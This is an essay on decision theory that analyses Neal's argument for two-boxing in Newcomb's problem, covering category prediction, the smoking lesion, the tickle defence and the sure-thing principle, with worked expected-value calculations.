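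Nobody interviews you in the impersonal problem either. Your choice is still evidence about what is in the box, unlike the friend's, but Viger and colleagues' argument relied on your make-up helping to determine what went in, and here it didn't. A one-boxer who accepts their argument could therefore accept two-boxing in the impersonal problem and still reject it in the standard one. But it is hard to say how much a predictor must learn about you before your choice and its prediction form one process, and this position needs an answer. A predictor that asks only for your address learns almost nothing about how you make decisions, and one that measures 20 attributes learns a little more. Viger and colleagues are willing to count facts as crude as how many philosophy courses someone has taken or how many children they have, so they can't easily dismiss category prediction as too shallow.

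### How much a participant can know

Category prediction is not a Newcomb problem for people who know both their own category and the predictor's rule for it, because the belief condition fails. In the example with two groups, a member of the large group who knows the rule should think that the box is full with probability 0.139, whichever act they choose. The expected value of taking one box is then $139,000 and that of taking both is $140,000, so EDT agrees with CDT. A member of the small group who knows the rule knows that the million is there and can take both boxes.

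Viger and colleagues open their paper with a quiz show that, on Neal's reading, fails for this reason. An oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, has interviewed two contestants. The first, a single parent of three, takes only the opaque box and wins $1 million. The second is a graduate student in philosophy, whose classmates scoff at the first for leaving $1,000 behind. The host asks the student whether Cassandra brought up her studies, and she replies that Cassandra asked about nothing else. She takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty and leaves mumbling that she would have got nothing if she had taken only that one.

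The philosopher is the butt of the joke, but Neal thinks she is right. She knows what Cassandra asked, and she can infer from her friends' scorn how philosophy students choose. She can therefore work out that the box is empty before she decides, and once she knows that, she should take the $1,000 according to EDT as well.

Neal tries to fix the story by making her a former military intelligence officer who has just started her degree and has never heard her classmates discuss the problem. If she thinks she is a typical philosophy student, her choice is now evidence of what the others would do. But her unusual career might make her doubt that she is typical. Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy students without being good at predicting former intelligence officers.

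Knowing every w, q and p doesn't spoil the problem if you don't know your own category, because you can still give probability R to the prediction being right, whichever act you choose. In the example, someone who doesn't know their group should put the chance at 0.770 either way, because their calculation is the same as the observer's. Nearly everyone knows their height, but most people don't know their brain volume or which variant of a gene they carry.

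The case is harder when you know your category but not how its members choose. You can easily be in that position. When the philosopher Robert Stalnaker first heard of Newcomb's problem, he assumed that nearly everyone would take both boxes and that a predictor could be about 90% accurate just by predicting two-boxing every time. He later acknowledged that he had been wrong. Measuring people's choices doesn't settle the matter either. In *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, one study found a one-boxing majority and another, which controlled better for beliefs about backwards causation, found a two-boxing majority.

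For this case, Neal calculates how likely you should think it is that the prediction is right, assuming that there are two categories, R is 0.7, and you initially consider every rate of one-boxing in each category equally likely. If the categories are the same size, the probability is exactly 0.7 for everyone. If they make up 80% and 20% of the population, it is 0.717 for members of the larger category and 0.631 for members of the smaller one. The predictor can reach its overall target while doing rather badly on a minority, and people who know they are in the minority should take that into account.

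Opinions about how each group behaves can weaken the link between your choice and the prediction even more. In Neal's most extreme example, you belong to the 20% category and start out expecting two-boxing to be more common in both categories, especially the large one. If you take both boxes, you should think there is only a 0.287 chance that the predictor foresaw it. This seems to be because the predictor must also be right about one-boxers, so it has to predict one-boxing for some people, and they are more likely to be in your group.

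The belief condition clearly fails here, but EDT still recommends one-boxing. The prediction is right with probability 0.769 given one-boxing, so taking one box has an expected value of $769,000. The box is full with probability 0.713 given two-boxing, so taking both has an expected value of $714,000. In general, EDT favours one box whenever the probability that the prediction is right given one-boxing and the probability that it is right given two-boxing add up to more than 1.001. They add up to exactly 1 if you know your category and its rule. As in the impersonal problem, the theories still give different recommendations even when the belief condition is far from met.

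Private facts about yourself are harder to deal with because the predictor can't choose or hide them. Neal models them as a further division that only you can see, such as whether you developed a headache while deliberating. With R = 0.7 and two equal categories on the predictor's side, a private trait you share with 80% of people raises your probability that the prediction is right to about 0.735, and one you share with 20% lowers it to 0.562. At 0.562 for each act, EDT still recommends taking one box, with an expected payoff of $562,000 compared with $439,000 for taking both.

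But this calculation assumes that the rates of one-boxing among people with and without the trait are unrelated. On that assumption, the figure must fall towards 0.5 as the trait gets rarer, because the choices of a tiny minority are no evidence about the majority that the predictor measured. And anyone's private facts, taken together, make up a very rare trait. The belief condition therefore can't hold if you know everything about yourself, unless you also think that people unlike you in these respects reason about boxes in much the same way as you do.

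Neal shows that the decline doesn't occur if nothing in your beliefs distinguishes one category from another, including how common they are. Your probability then stays at exactly R. This condition fits someone who has no idea whether their headache is unusual, but not the former intelligence officer. For people like her, the conflict between EDT and CDT depends on a less precise judgement that their reasoning isn't independent of everyone else's. That judgement is fairly easy to accept because EDT needs only a small correlation.

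### Whether anyone could face the problem

Many philosophers have doubted that Newcomb's problem could arise, and J. L. Mackie thought that it "simply cannot occur". In *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation* (Mackie 1977), the Being has correctly predicted every player so far, and Mackie objected that no conceivable situation fits everything we would naturally take the story to include. Category prediction doesn't refute this, because it replaces the perfect record with an accuracy of perhaps 0.7 or 0.8. Neal himself thinks that near-perfect prediction would require simulating a person's thoughts. He answers that EDT and CDT already recommend different choices at 0.51, so the dispute between them never needed a perfect record. That seems right about the theories, but it will be less satisfying to people who, like Nozick, feel torn only when the predictor is almost certain to be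 right.

Isaac Levi doubted that the problem is well specified. He argued that a high overall success rate leaves the solution indeterminate, since it doesn't fix how often the predictor is right about one-boxers. Category prediction fully resolves this doubt, because its two equations set the accuracy for each kind of chooser.

José Luis Bermúdez made the most demanding objection in his 2018 chapter "Does Newcomb's Problem Actually Exist?". He counts a decision as a Newcomb problem only if EDT and CDT disagree about it. Gallow explains in *Newcomb's Problem*, edited by Arif Ahmed, that Bermúdez thinks that in realistic cases you can learn everything there is to know about the prediction before you choose. Your choice then gives you no further evidence about the prediction, so the two theories agree. Bermúdez ended with a challenge to describe a complete decision problem and explain how a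 rational person could come to have the probabilities it requires.

Neal presents category prediction as an answer to that challenge, and it answers much of it. He explains where the probabilities come from and which gaps in knowledge they depend on. The predictor can keep its categories secret, so a participant may collect all the available information and still not know what is in the box.

In a footnote quoted in *against newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025), Bermúdez insists that the chooser must know her own probabilities and utilities, and must know that she maximises expected utility. Someone who knows all that, and knows which formula she follows, can tell what she will do as soon as she has done the calculation. She then learns nothing new from her act, as in the argument of Eells and Jeffrey. Spencer, in *Newcomb's Problem*, summarises Bermúdez's thesis as the claim that an *ideal* agent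 cannot face the problem. Neal's scenarios do not refute that claim, because they are about ordinary people, who can think hard and still not be sure which rule they will end up following, or why. This limitation matters less than it may appear, since the question is what such people should do.

In the blog post *against newcomb*, thiagovscoelho argues that to be in Newcomb's problem, you must know that your act will probably match the prediction before you know what the act is. According to the post, you could know this only through some mechanism that links the two. Any such mechanism either settles your choice in advance, in which case you have no decision to make, or leaves it open, in which case you have no right to expect a match. Category prediction is a counterexample to the second claim. The people in the predictor's samples were also free to deliberate, and their choices still followed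 a pattern. If you have no reason to think that your deliberation is different in kind from theirs, you can expect a match 77% of the time without knowing what you will choose.

The blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* proposes a realistic way to predict an individual. In its example, you have swallowed a pill that blocks new memories for a few minutes. An experimenter tells you that you faced the same boxes yesterday, also after taking the pill, and that the opaque box is full today only if you took just that box yesterday. Because the sample is your own earlier self, it is far easier to believe that you are typical of it. But you heard the same speech yesterday, so you may not be able to rule out that today is the first round. If you can't, your choice may *cause* tomorrow's box to be full, and then CDT also gives you a reason to one-box. Category prediction avoids this complication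 because it samples other people.

Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, objects to all these efforts. He argues that the puzzle comes from an inexplicable link between choice and prediction, so anyone who supplies a plausible mechanism has replaced it with another problem. He cites Richard Jeffrey, who late in life stopped regarding Newcomb's problem as a genuine decision problem and compared such problems to Escher's endless staircase. If the link must be inexplicable, category prediction does replace the problem. But the rules require only that you don't know the prediction, not that the predictor's success has no explanation. Slezak's own version has a demon that is right 95% of the time, which leaves room for ordinary error.

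As with the impersonal problem, Neal only needs his version to be imaginable in detail. He regards it as an empirical question whether real participants would meet the belief condition. An imaginable case is enough for asking what a participant should do, though it doesn't show that people often face such choices in ordinary life.

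## Ordinary and medical choices where causal reasoning is accepted

In ordinary life, people seldom reject an act because it would be a bad sign. If a neighbour who has heard the forecast takes an umbrella to work, you can expect rain, but you don't leave your own umbrella at home in the hope of a dry day. EDT and CDT both support taking it, since umbrellas don't affect the weather and your choice gives you no evidence about it beyond what you have already heard. An everyday choice favours CDT over EDT only if the act is still a sign of something bad, given what you know, and people are right to go ahead anyway.

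### Choosing as intervening

Sloman and Hagmayer (2006), in *The causal psycho-logic of choice*, proposed that people think of choosing as an *intervention*, which fixes something from outside instead of leaving it to its normal causes. For example, a high thermometer reading is normally a sign of fever, but not if you have just dipped the thermometer in hot tea. On this theory, people deliberate by imagining interventions in a simplified model of what causes what.

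Hagmayer and Sloman (2009), in *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*, tested the theory in four experiments. In the first two, participants chose according to the causal structure behind a scenario rather than the statistical relation between actions and outcomes. Suppose dog owners are healthier than other people. Someone who reasons causally might get a dog if they think walking it keeps people fit, but not if they think people with more free time are both healthier and more likely to own dogs. In the last two experiments, participants treated choices and interventions similarly. Hagmayer and Sloman also discuss cases, such as self-deception, where people get the causal inference wrong.

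A later test supports the theory but shows that this reasoning is rough. In *Causal reasoning in decision making*, Saito and Shimazaki (2010) gave participants a model in which one cause had several effects. They asked for probabilities given a deliberately chosen action, an intervention and a mere observation. The estimates for choices resembled those for interventions, but they didn't reflect differences in the base rate (how common something was initially). In a second experiment, which varied the strength of the causal links, participants neglected the common cause. Such neglect does no harm when one act dominates, because that act is then best under CDT at any base rate, but it could lead to mistakes when neither act dominates.

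None of this shows that people follow CDT rather than EDT. If you believe that your choice is an intervention, you believe that it is no evidence about any hidden cause, so EDT recommends the same option as CDT. The theories differ only for someone who accepts that the choice is a symptom of a hidden cause. Participants who judged choices like interventions apparently didn't accept that, and in some situations they would be mistaken. If a hidden factor influences what people decide after deliberating, then deciding is not an intervention, because its normal causes still affect it.

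The subjects in Krueger and Clement's experiments, by contrast, readily treated their own answers as evidence about other people. The tasks were very different, but people may find it easier to ignore what their choice indicates about a cause inside them than what it indicates about other people.

People also need a causal story to reason from. The experiments in *Choosing between Causal Interpretations*, a CESifo working paper, gave subjects correlational data and conflicting accounts of what caused the correlation. Some subjects followed whichever account predicted attractive outcomes, some chose cautiously, and some checked how well each account fitted the data. Philosophers' medical examples avoid this difficulty by stating the cause outright.

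### The smoking lesion

The most discussed of these examples has the same structure as Nozick's inherited disease. Neal takes his version from Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT. Susan is deciding whether to smoke. She believes that smoking is strongly correlated with lung cancer, but only because a lesion tends to cause both:

smoking ← lesion → cancer

Smoking itself does her no harm. She prefers to smoke whether or not she will get cancer, so smoking dominates.

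An example with invented numbers illustrates how the theories disagree. Suppose that half of a population of 1,000 has the lesion. Of those with the lesion, 80% smoke and 50% get cancer. Of those without it, 20% smoke and 10% get cancer.

| | Smokers | Smokers who get cancer | Non-smokers | Non-smokers who get cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| No lesion | 100 | 10 (10%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
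| Everyone | 500 | 210 (42%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

Smokers and non-smokers have the same risk within each of the first two rows, so knowing whether you have the lesion screens off smoking from cancer. Susan doesn't know which row she is in. If the pleasure of smoking is worth 1 to her and cancer costs her 100, a first application of EDT gives:

V(smoke) = 1 − 0.42 × 100 = −41

V(abstain) = −0.18 × 100 = −18

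CDT uses her overall chance of cancer, which is 30%, for both acts:

U(smoke) = 1 − 0.30 × 100 = −29

U(abstain) = −0.30 × 100 = −30

CDT recommends smoking no matter how bad cancer is. On this calculation, EDT recommends abstaining if cancer is more than about 4.2 times as bad as smoking is pleasant.

Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* describes another way to reach the causal answer, which Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed in 1994. They treat Susan's option as an intervention, an outside cause of her smoking that has no connection to the lesion. Her chance of cancer is then 30% whether she intervenes to smoke or to abstain. EDT's own formula therefore favours smoking, with an expected utility of −29 compared with −30 for abstaining.

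This result depends on whether Susan may regard her choice as unconnected to the lesion. Schwarz, in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, finds three problems with the proposal and suggests that fixing them leads roughly back to the earlier causal theories of David Lewis and Brian Skyrms. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, notes that this independence can also fail if you already have evidence about the effects of your choice.

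### How far the agreement goes

Ahmed thinks it is clear that Susan should smoke, and Neal writes that, as far as he knows, everyone accepts this. Stern, however, describes a disagreement. In his version of the case, "Big Tobacco's Dream", a genetic condition explains the entire correlation between smoking and lung cancer. Causal decision theorists say that you should smoke, while evidential decision theorists, according to Stern, say that you have a cancer-related reason not to, which outweighs the pleasure if you hate cancer enough.

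Stern's added condition, that the correlation must persist given everything you know, makes the two reports compatible. In Ahmed's example, Susan knows what she wants, and he thinks this knowledge removes the correlation for her. So the agreement Neal describes covers a case in which EDT, properly applied, may also recommend smoking. If the correlation persists and cancer is bad enough, EDT recommends abstaining, and one of the two camps has a reason to reject that recommendation.

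The agreement doesn't extend to every similar case either. In one of Stern's examples, smoking does cause lung cancer, but only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle reveals that yours will turn black. Some versions of CDT give you a reason to abstain, while others, including Lewis's, support smoking, roughly because the outcome is already fixed. Neal also mentions the "Murder Lesion", which Andy Egan has discussed. In that case neither act dominates, so CDT's advice depends on how likely you think you are to have the lesion, and the act you are considering affects that probability. The smoking lesion is an unusually favourable case for causal reasoning because it has a dominant act and a fully specified cause.

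### The tickle defence

Evidential decision theorists have a standard explanation of why Susan should smoke. The lesion makes people smoke by giving them a desire for cigarettes, which philosophers call a "tickle". Once Susan notices the desire, she already has the bad news about the lesion, and smoking adds nothing to it:

cancer ← lesion → desire → smoking

Suppose that 90% of people with the lesion have the craving and 10% of people without it do. Susan has the craving, so her chance of having the lesion is 0.9 and her chance of cancer is 0.46 (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1). Both chances are the same whether or not she smokes, as long as whatever separates cravers who smoke from cravers who don't is unrelated to the lesion. Under EDT, smoking now has an expected value of −45 and abstaining has −46, so EDT recommends smoking. This holds even though the craving is an imperfect sign of the lesion,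 provided that the lesion affects smoking only through the craving and Susan is aware of the craving.

That is still a demanding condition. With these values, EDT recommends smoking only if the chance of cancer is less than one percentage point higher given smoking than given abstaining. If the lesion also makes people slightly more impulsive, in a way they can't detect in themselves, the remaining correlation could easily exceed that. This makes the tickle defence fragile, although the same arithmetic helped Neal's argument in the impersonal problem, where a small correlation between your choice and other people's was enough for EDT and CDT to disagree.

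Eells and Jeffrey's argument about Newcomb's problem is a version of this defence that needs no conscious craving. It replaces the craving with Susan's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, which Eells called a "metatickle".

Huttegger objects that Eells never makes clear where these beliefs and desires come from, or whether they are the ones you start with or the ones you form while deliberating. Jeffrey's answer was that you act on the ones you have at the end. But deliberation can change what you believe about the lesion. If Susan notices that she is leaning towards abstaining, she has some evidence that she doesn't have the lesion. This changes the expected values of her options, which may change her inclination again. Skyrms described this feedback loop and, according to Huttegger, showed that even on Eells's and Jeffrey's assumptions it doesn't reliably bring EDT and CDT into agreement.

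The tickle defence therefore makes it harder to cite the case in support of CDT, even though it doesn't prove that EDT always gives the accepted answer. If Susan's desire screens off her act, both theories recommend smoking, so the agreement that she should smoke can't favour either. Otherwise the theories conflict, but then it is no longer clear that everyone agrees she should smoke. Ahmed observes that a person who can sense the tickle is not in a real smoking lesion situation, meaning one that could help decide between the theories, and Neal concedes the point.

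Neal doubts, however, that the tickle defence explains why people think Susan should smoke. He calls it "perhaps too clever" and suspects that people reason causally and that the defence is an attempt to remove the causality afterwards. Hagmayer and Sloman's participants did respond to causal structure, which fits his suspicion that people reason causally. But people might also think Susan should smoke because they see her choice as an intervention, and so not as evidence that she has the lesion. An evidential decision theorist who shared that belief would also advise her to smoke.

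### A lesion that changes how people decide

Neal needs a version in which no craving or belief gives the news away, because he wants to use the lesion as a step towards Newcomb's problem. His solution is to have the lesion influence which decision rule people follow:

cancer ← lesion → decision rule → smoking

Nozick had considered a scenario of this kind in 1969. Ahmed and Eells both mention the possibility and reject it.

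Ahmed objects that a lesion affecting only people's choice of rule would be absurd. A lesion that makes people smoke should do so whether or not they know about the correlation between smoking and cancer. But this lesion would make no difference to someone who has never heard of the correlation, because neither rule gives them a reason to abstain. Any realistic lesion must therefore cause smoking in some other way.

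Neal accepts this reasoning for a population in which some people are unaware of the correlation, and replies with a story in which everyone is aware of it. At one time, everyone mistakenly believed that smoking was correlated with cancer but did not cause it. Everyone wanted to smoke, but they wanted to avoid cancer much more. Some smoked and others refrained. Later research found a real correlation. A trial that randomly assigned people to smoke or not found no difference in cancer rates, which showed that the correlation wasn't causal. Interviews found no difference between the beliefs and desires of smokers and non-smokers. Everyone now knows all of this.

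According to Neal, the only explanation left seems to be a common cause of both cancer and the decision rule a person uses. People with the lesion tend to use a rule such as CDT, which recommends smoking, while others tend to use a rule that recommends abstaining. He admits this story is implausible but thinks it isn't much more so than the usual one.

The story is coherent, but it needs more detail to rule out other explanations. People may have desires that interviews don't reveal, and smokers and non-smokers may follow the same rule but differ in how well they apply it. A correlation can also arise without a common cause if researchers look only at a selected group. In an example from Stern, two genetic conditions cause shortness on a certain planet. One also disposes people to smoke, and the other disposes them to get lung cancer. Muggsy, who lives there, knows he is short. If he lacks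 one condition, he is more likely to have the other, so abstaining from smoking would be a sign that he will get cancer. Researchers in Neal's story could rule out this explanation by studying the whole population.

Ahmed's objection is still somewhat plausible as a point about biology. It is hard to see how a lesion could influence only the choice between two abstract rules. It could more plausibly affect some broader trait, such as how strongly a person feels that past events are beyond their control. That trait would probably influence other decisions too, so Susan might discover it from her past choices, which would give her another tickle. But Neal notes that Ahmed, writing about the prisoner's dilemma, argued that a common cause that affects how people deliberate can undermine the tickle defence. That argument is in tension with his calling such a cause absurd here.

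Eells based his objection on rationality instead of biology. He held that whether a common cause is present can affect only a rational agent's beliefs and desires, not the decision rule the agent applies to them. A rational Susan, who knows some decision theory, would expect the same of other rational people.

Neal replies that this requires everyone involved to be perfectly rational, not merely trying to be. They would all have to know whether EDT, CDT or some other theory is correct, and none of them could have made a mistake. The history of Newcomb's problem suggests this is unrealistic, since many careful people have been wrong about it for decades, whichever side is right. Neal's reply seems sufficient. Susan may be confident that her rule is the rational one, but she knows that people who use the other rule are just as confident, so she can infer little from her own confidence about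 whether she has the lesion.

### What EDT recommends in the variant

Neal concludes that EDT seems to recommend abstaining in this version, since no tickle comes before the decision, while CDT still recommends smoking. He leaves open whether some argument might lead EDT to a different answer.

Knowledge of your own decision rule could serve as the tickle. Suppose that 42% of people whose rule favours smoking get cancer, and 18% of people whose rule favours abstaining do. If Susan is certain that her rule is EDT, and the lesion influences smoking only through the rule, her chance of cancer is 18% whatever she does. EDT then recommends smoking. But if everyone who follows EDT knew that they did, they would all smoke, and the two rules would no longer lead to different behaviour. The variant is therefore possible only if many people aren't sure how they will end up reasoning.

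EDT's advice changes only if Susan is nearly certain which rule she follows. Suppose that people act as their rule recommends 95% of the time, and that their lapses are unrelated to the lesion. With the same values for smoking and cancer, EDT recommends abstaining unless Susan is about 99.8% certain of her rule. A philosopher who has defended one theory for years might be that certain, but most people have never considered the question, and for them the two theories conflict.

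So the variant does what Neal needs, but it lacks the original's advantage of universal agreement. He thinks the causal intuition carries over, and he asks how an evidential decision theorist who would smoke in the original case could explain it away. They can answer that Susan has already got the news from her craving in the original case, but has not got it from anything in the variant. For them, the missing tickle is a reason to decide the two cases differently, so the parallel fails Nozick's requirement.

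Neal supports his intuition with a more ordinary example, in which you notice that people who make good decisions by your standards get cancer more often than people who make bad ones, perhaps because some gene affects both thinking and cancer risk. He asks whether you would believe that you could avoid cancer by acting in a way you regard as irrational, and whether this is even coherent. The example is persuasive if you already judge decisions by their effects. Someone who judges decisions by how good the news they provide is would say that an act indicating better health is to that extent a better decision, so the example gives them no independent reason to change their mind.

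In Neal's other argument, Susan can pay a small sum to learn whether she has the lesion, and the knowledge has no value to her in itself. CDT recommends smoking whatever the answer, so it recommends not paying. According to Neal, EDT would recommend paying and then smoking regardless of the result, which he considers clearly irrational.

EDT does not generally recommend that with the numbers used here. Susan knows that she will smoke once she has the result. If taking the test is no evidence about the lesion and she thinks she is as likely to have it as not, her chance of cancer is 30%, and the test is worth −29 to her before the fee. Abstaining without the test is worth −18, so EDT recommends refusing the test even if it is free. It recommends paying only if she thinks her chance of cancer after taking the test would be below 19%, which requires her to be nearly sure beforehand that she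 would abstain without the test.

Refusing free information because you know you would act on it is also strange advice, so a version of Neal's complaint still applies. Ahmed answers a similar argument about Newcomb's problem by holding that the choices before and after the test are different problems. Abstaining is a good sign before the test but has no evidential value afterwards. That makes EDT's advice consistent, but it will reassure only someone who already thinks a good sign can be a reason to act.

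## The argument from accepted cases to the standard problem

Neal addresses his argument to people who would take one box, and he accepts Nozick's warning that repeating the case for two boxes "loudly and slowly" won't help. He starts instead from the smoking lesion, where most people already choose as CDT recommends, and works towards Newcomb's problem one change at a time. The paper appeared in late August 2026 and seems to have drawn no published replies by early December, but several older arguments apply to it directly.

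### Four verdicts and one principle

Neal doesn't number his premises, but his argument needs these four:

1. Susan should smoke if the lesion causes smoking by giving people a desire for cigarettes.
2. She should also smoke if the lesion works by influencing which decision rule people follow.
3. You should take both boxes in the impersonal Newcomb problem.
4. You should take both boxes in the standard problem if the predictor relies on categories.

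He appeals to the same principle each time. Suppose one act is better for you than the alternative in every circumstance, but choosing it leads you to expect a bad circumstance, such as cancer or an empty box. If the act is bad news only because you are uncertain about a common cause of the act and the circumstance, the bad news is no reason to avoid the act. Statisticians rely on a similar idea when they attribute a correlation to *confounding* rather than to a causal effect. Sjölander treats the link between smoking and cancer in the lesion case as a standard example of confounding.

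Anyone who accepts this principle can apply it directly to Newcomb's problem without the other cases. Those cases matter to someone who doubts the principle, because agreement about them would count in its favour. Nearly everyone accepts premise 1, but EDT can support it through the tickle defence, without the principle. A defender of EDT can reject premise 2 because it does depend on the principle. Neal therefore lacks a case where nearly everyone accepts CDT's verdict and EDT's verdict clearly differs.

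Ahmed accepts premise 1 but not premise 2, and a defender of EDT who finds the lesion in premise 2 possible can say that Susan should abstain. Neal suspects that some people would smoke in both lesion cases but still take one box in the impersonal problem. They need to explain why they treat a lesion differently from whatever shapes a population's choices.

Viger and colleagues agree that a common cause links a player's choice to the prediction but still recommend taking one box, so they reject the principle itself. People can therefore agree on the causal structure of Newcomb's problem and still disagree about what to do.

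### Common causes that are harder to picture

According to Neal, some people would smoke in the lesion case but take only one box because the common cause gets harder to picture at each step. It is easy to imagine that a lesion causes cancer, and not much harder to imagine that it makes people want cigarettes, since hot sun makes us want water. But in premise 2, you have to believe that a physical condition can change how you reason. Few people have experienced that, though strokes and brain injuries show that it happens. The idea also conflicts with our sense that our reasoning is free, even though we count on other people being predictable.

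In the impersonal problem, no single factor corresponds to the lesion. Neal imagines that the population is all adults in Toronto and that R is 0.8. If you see yourself as a typical Torontonian, you should think it 80% likely that your choice matches the majority's, but it is hard to say why. Perhaps the climate affects how people there think. Members of old Toronto families may share genes that influence their reasoning, and newcomers may have genes that influenced both their move to the city and their choice of boxes. Or perhaps you and many others bought the same book. You don't know which of these factors matter, or whether they favour one box or two.

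Neal considers it a great advantage of CDT that you don't need to know which of these factors is at work. None of them would let your choice affect what is in the box, so CDT recommends taking two boxes regardless. If you discovered that something unique to you had decided your choice, EDT's advice would change accordingly, but CDT's would not.

Toronto differs from the lesion in another way, which Neal doesn't discuss. Some people have the lesion and others don't, so researchers can compare them and observe the correlation. But there is only one Toronto, and either every box there is full or none is. No record of past players could show that Torontonian one-boxers find the million more often than two-boxers do. Your choice is evidence about the million only because you are uncertain about Torontonians. This makes no difference to EDT, which uses your own probabilities wherever they come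 from. But some one-boxers are impressed mainly by the predictor's record, and they could take both boxes in Toronto without giving up one-boxing in the standard problem.

For the standard problem, Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. Most of the Italians eat spaghetti, are Catholic and have read *The Divine Comedy*, while the Norwegians are mostly Protestant and have read *Peer Gynt*. Some of the differences between the two groups may affect how people reason about the boxes, and others are irrelevant. The predictor is right 80% of the time, but you don't know how it makes its predictions. It may have seen church membership lists, library records, bowling scores or restaurant orders.

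As you reach for both boxes, you expect the opaque one to be empty, but you can only guess why. Even if ancestry matters, you don't know whether reading Dante inclines people towards one box or two. In the lesion case, you can picture having the lesion and not having it, and see that smoking is better either way. In the town case, you would have to picture an enormous number of possible causes, which Neal thinks is why people fail to see that taking both boxes is better under all of them.

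If he is right, people should find two-boxing more obvious when the cause is simple. In the Less Wrong post *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*, the predictor looks only at your DNA and leaves the opaque box empty if you have a "two-boxing gene". The post compares this case with the smoking lesion and notes that the predictor does little more than translate genes into money. Yet it presumes that most Less Wrong readers would take one box. That is only a guess about an unusual group, but obscure causes can't explain one-boxing in a case with a single gene. Neal says that people rightly distrust single-gene stories. But the smoking lesion is just as simple and no more realistic, and it doesn't seem to provoke the same distrust.

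### When every causal story favours the same act

Neal's last step is to infer that, since taking both boxes is best under every possible causal story, it is also best when you don't know which story is true. This applies the *sure-thing principle*, which the statistician Leonard Savage made an axiom of decision theory in 1954. As Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir state it in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, if you prefer x to y knowing that some event occurred, and also prefer x to y knowing that it didn't, then you should prefer x to y when you don't know whether it occurred.

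The principle applies only if your act doesn't change how likely the event is. Otherwise, it would justify never studying for an exam, because an evening off is more pleasant whether you pass or fail. In CDT, this condition is met if the act neither causes nor prevents the event. In EDT, the act must also not be evidence about whether the event occurs.

A simplified version of the town, with invented numbers, illustrates the difference. Half of the people are Italian and half are Norwegian, and the predictor bases its predictions on ancestry alone. You are Italian, you think you are typical of the Italians, and you consider two stories equally likely. In story A, 80% of Italians and 20% of Norwegians would take one box, so the predictor fills the box for Italians. In story B, the percentages are reversed, so your box is empty.

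| | Story A (your box is full) | Story B (your box is empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Payoff from both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Probability of the story if you take one box | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability of the story if you take both | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Both theories recommend two boxes if you know which story is true. If you don't, CDT gives the stories the same weights for both acts, and two-boxing is better by $1,000. EDT uses different weights for each act:

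V(both boxes) − V(one box) = 1,000 + 1,000,000 × [Pr(full | both boxes) − Pr(full | one box)]

= 1,000 + 1,000,000 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −599,000

The $1,000 is two-boxing's advantage under every story. The other term measures how much worse the news is if you take both boxes, and the sure-thing principle leaves it out. A defender of EDT can therefore consistently agree that taking both boxes is best under each story and deny that it is best when the story is unknown. The inference works only if we read the condition causally, and the two sides disagree about whether to read it that way.

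How much the causal story includes also matters. Suppose you learn that ancestry is the relevant factor and that *The Divine Comedy* makes Italians choose differently, but not whether it inclines them towards one box or two. You now understand the causal structure quite well, but your choice is still evidence about whether the box is full, so EDT still recommends one box. EDT recommends two boxes only when you know enough to fix the probability of a full box regardless of your act. Neal does ask us to imagine knowing "all the details", but then two-boxing may seem so clearly right because of what we know about the box, not what we know about causes.

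### Paying to learn the cause

The philosopher John Pollock used the sure-thing idea in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the Newcomb problem* (2010). He held that the usual arguments for taking one box and for taking two are both incomplete, but that asking how the predictor makes its predictions can complete the case for a form of causal decision theory. In the story that Neal retells, the predictor relies on a gene variant, and you can take a test that reveals which variant you have and therefore whether the box is full. Pollock claimed that everyone would agree to take both boxes after either result, so you should take both without the test and shouldn't pay $500 for it.

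Neal doubts that the agreement is universal, since some people who reject both EDT and CDT would take one box even if both boxes were transparent. But EDT and CDT do agree about what to do after the test. Ahmed replies in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) that learning the result changes the problem. Your choice is a symptom of what is in the box only before the test, so different acts can be rational before and after it. One could object that this change is irrelevant because you learn nothing new from the test about what your choice *causes*. Ahmed answers that this objection assumes EDT is false.

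That reply seems sound, though limited. It repeats the earlier point about the sure-thing principle, since the test removes the connection that made one-boxing attractive under EDT. Ahmed supports the reply with two examples, but Neal finds them too unlike Newcomb's problem to help.

Pollock first assumes that the gene affects only people's initial intuitions, and that people who think the problem through will take both boxes whichever variant they have. If the variants are equally common, these people receive $501,000 on average. Neal, who shares Pollock's conclusion, objects that they then have no reason to expect an empty box when they take both. The belief condition therefore fails, and they don't face Newcomb's problem. Pollock later suggests that a more complex property might determine people's choices even after careful thought, but he doubts that they would then really be choosing.

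Neal prefers to ask whether you should pay for the information. Suppose that after the prediction, someone offers to tell you, for $500, which variant you have. Such offers must be rare, because otherwise the predictor's data would be misleading. You will take both boxes whatever you learn, so Neal asks why you wouldn't take both now and keep the $500.

EDT doesn't usually recommend paying here either, as the earlier calculation for Susan's test would suggest. Let c be how likely you think it is, before the offer, that you will take one box, and let R be 0.8. If accepting the offer is no evidence about your gene, the value of paying for the test and then taking both boxes is:

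1,000,000 × [0.8c + 0.2(1 − c)] + 1,000 − 500

At c = 0.5 this comes to $500,500, while taking one box without the test is worth $800,000. EDT recommends paying only if c is above about 0.999. Neal's charge that EDT wastes money on useless information is therefore correct only for people who are almost certain they will one-box.

As with Susan's test, EDT recommends refusing the information even when it is free. At c = 0.5, a follower of EDT expects $501,000 if they take a free test, which is $299,000 less than they expect from one-boxing without knowing the result. They should therefore be willing to pay nearly $299,000 to stop someone from telling them the result, which many people will find harder to accept than one-boxing itself.

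### What Shafir and Tversky found

If two-boxing is right, Neal needs to explain why so many people take one box. He borrows an explanation from experiments that Shafir and Tversky published in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). Most of their questions concerned the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Participants only sometimes knew the other player's move before choosing.

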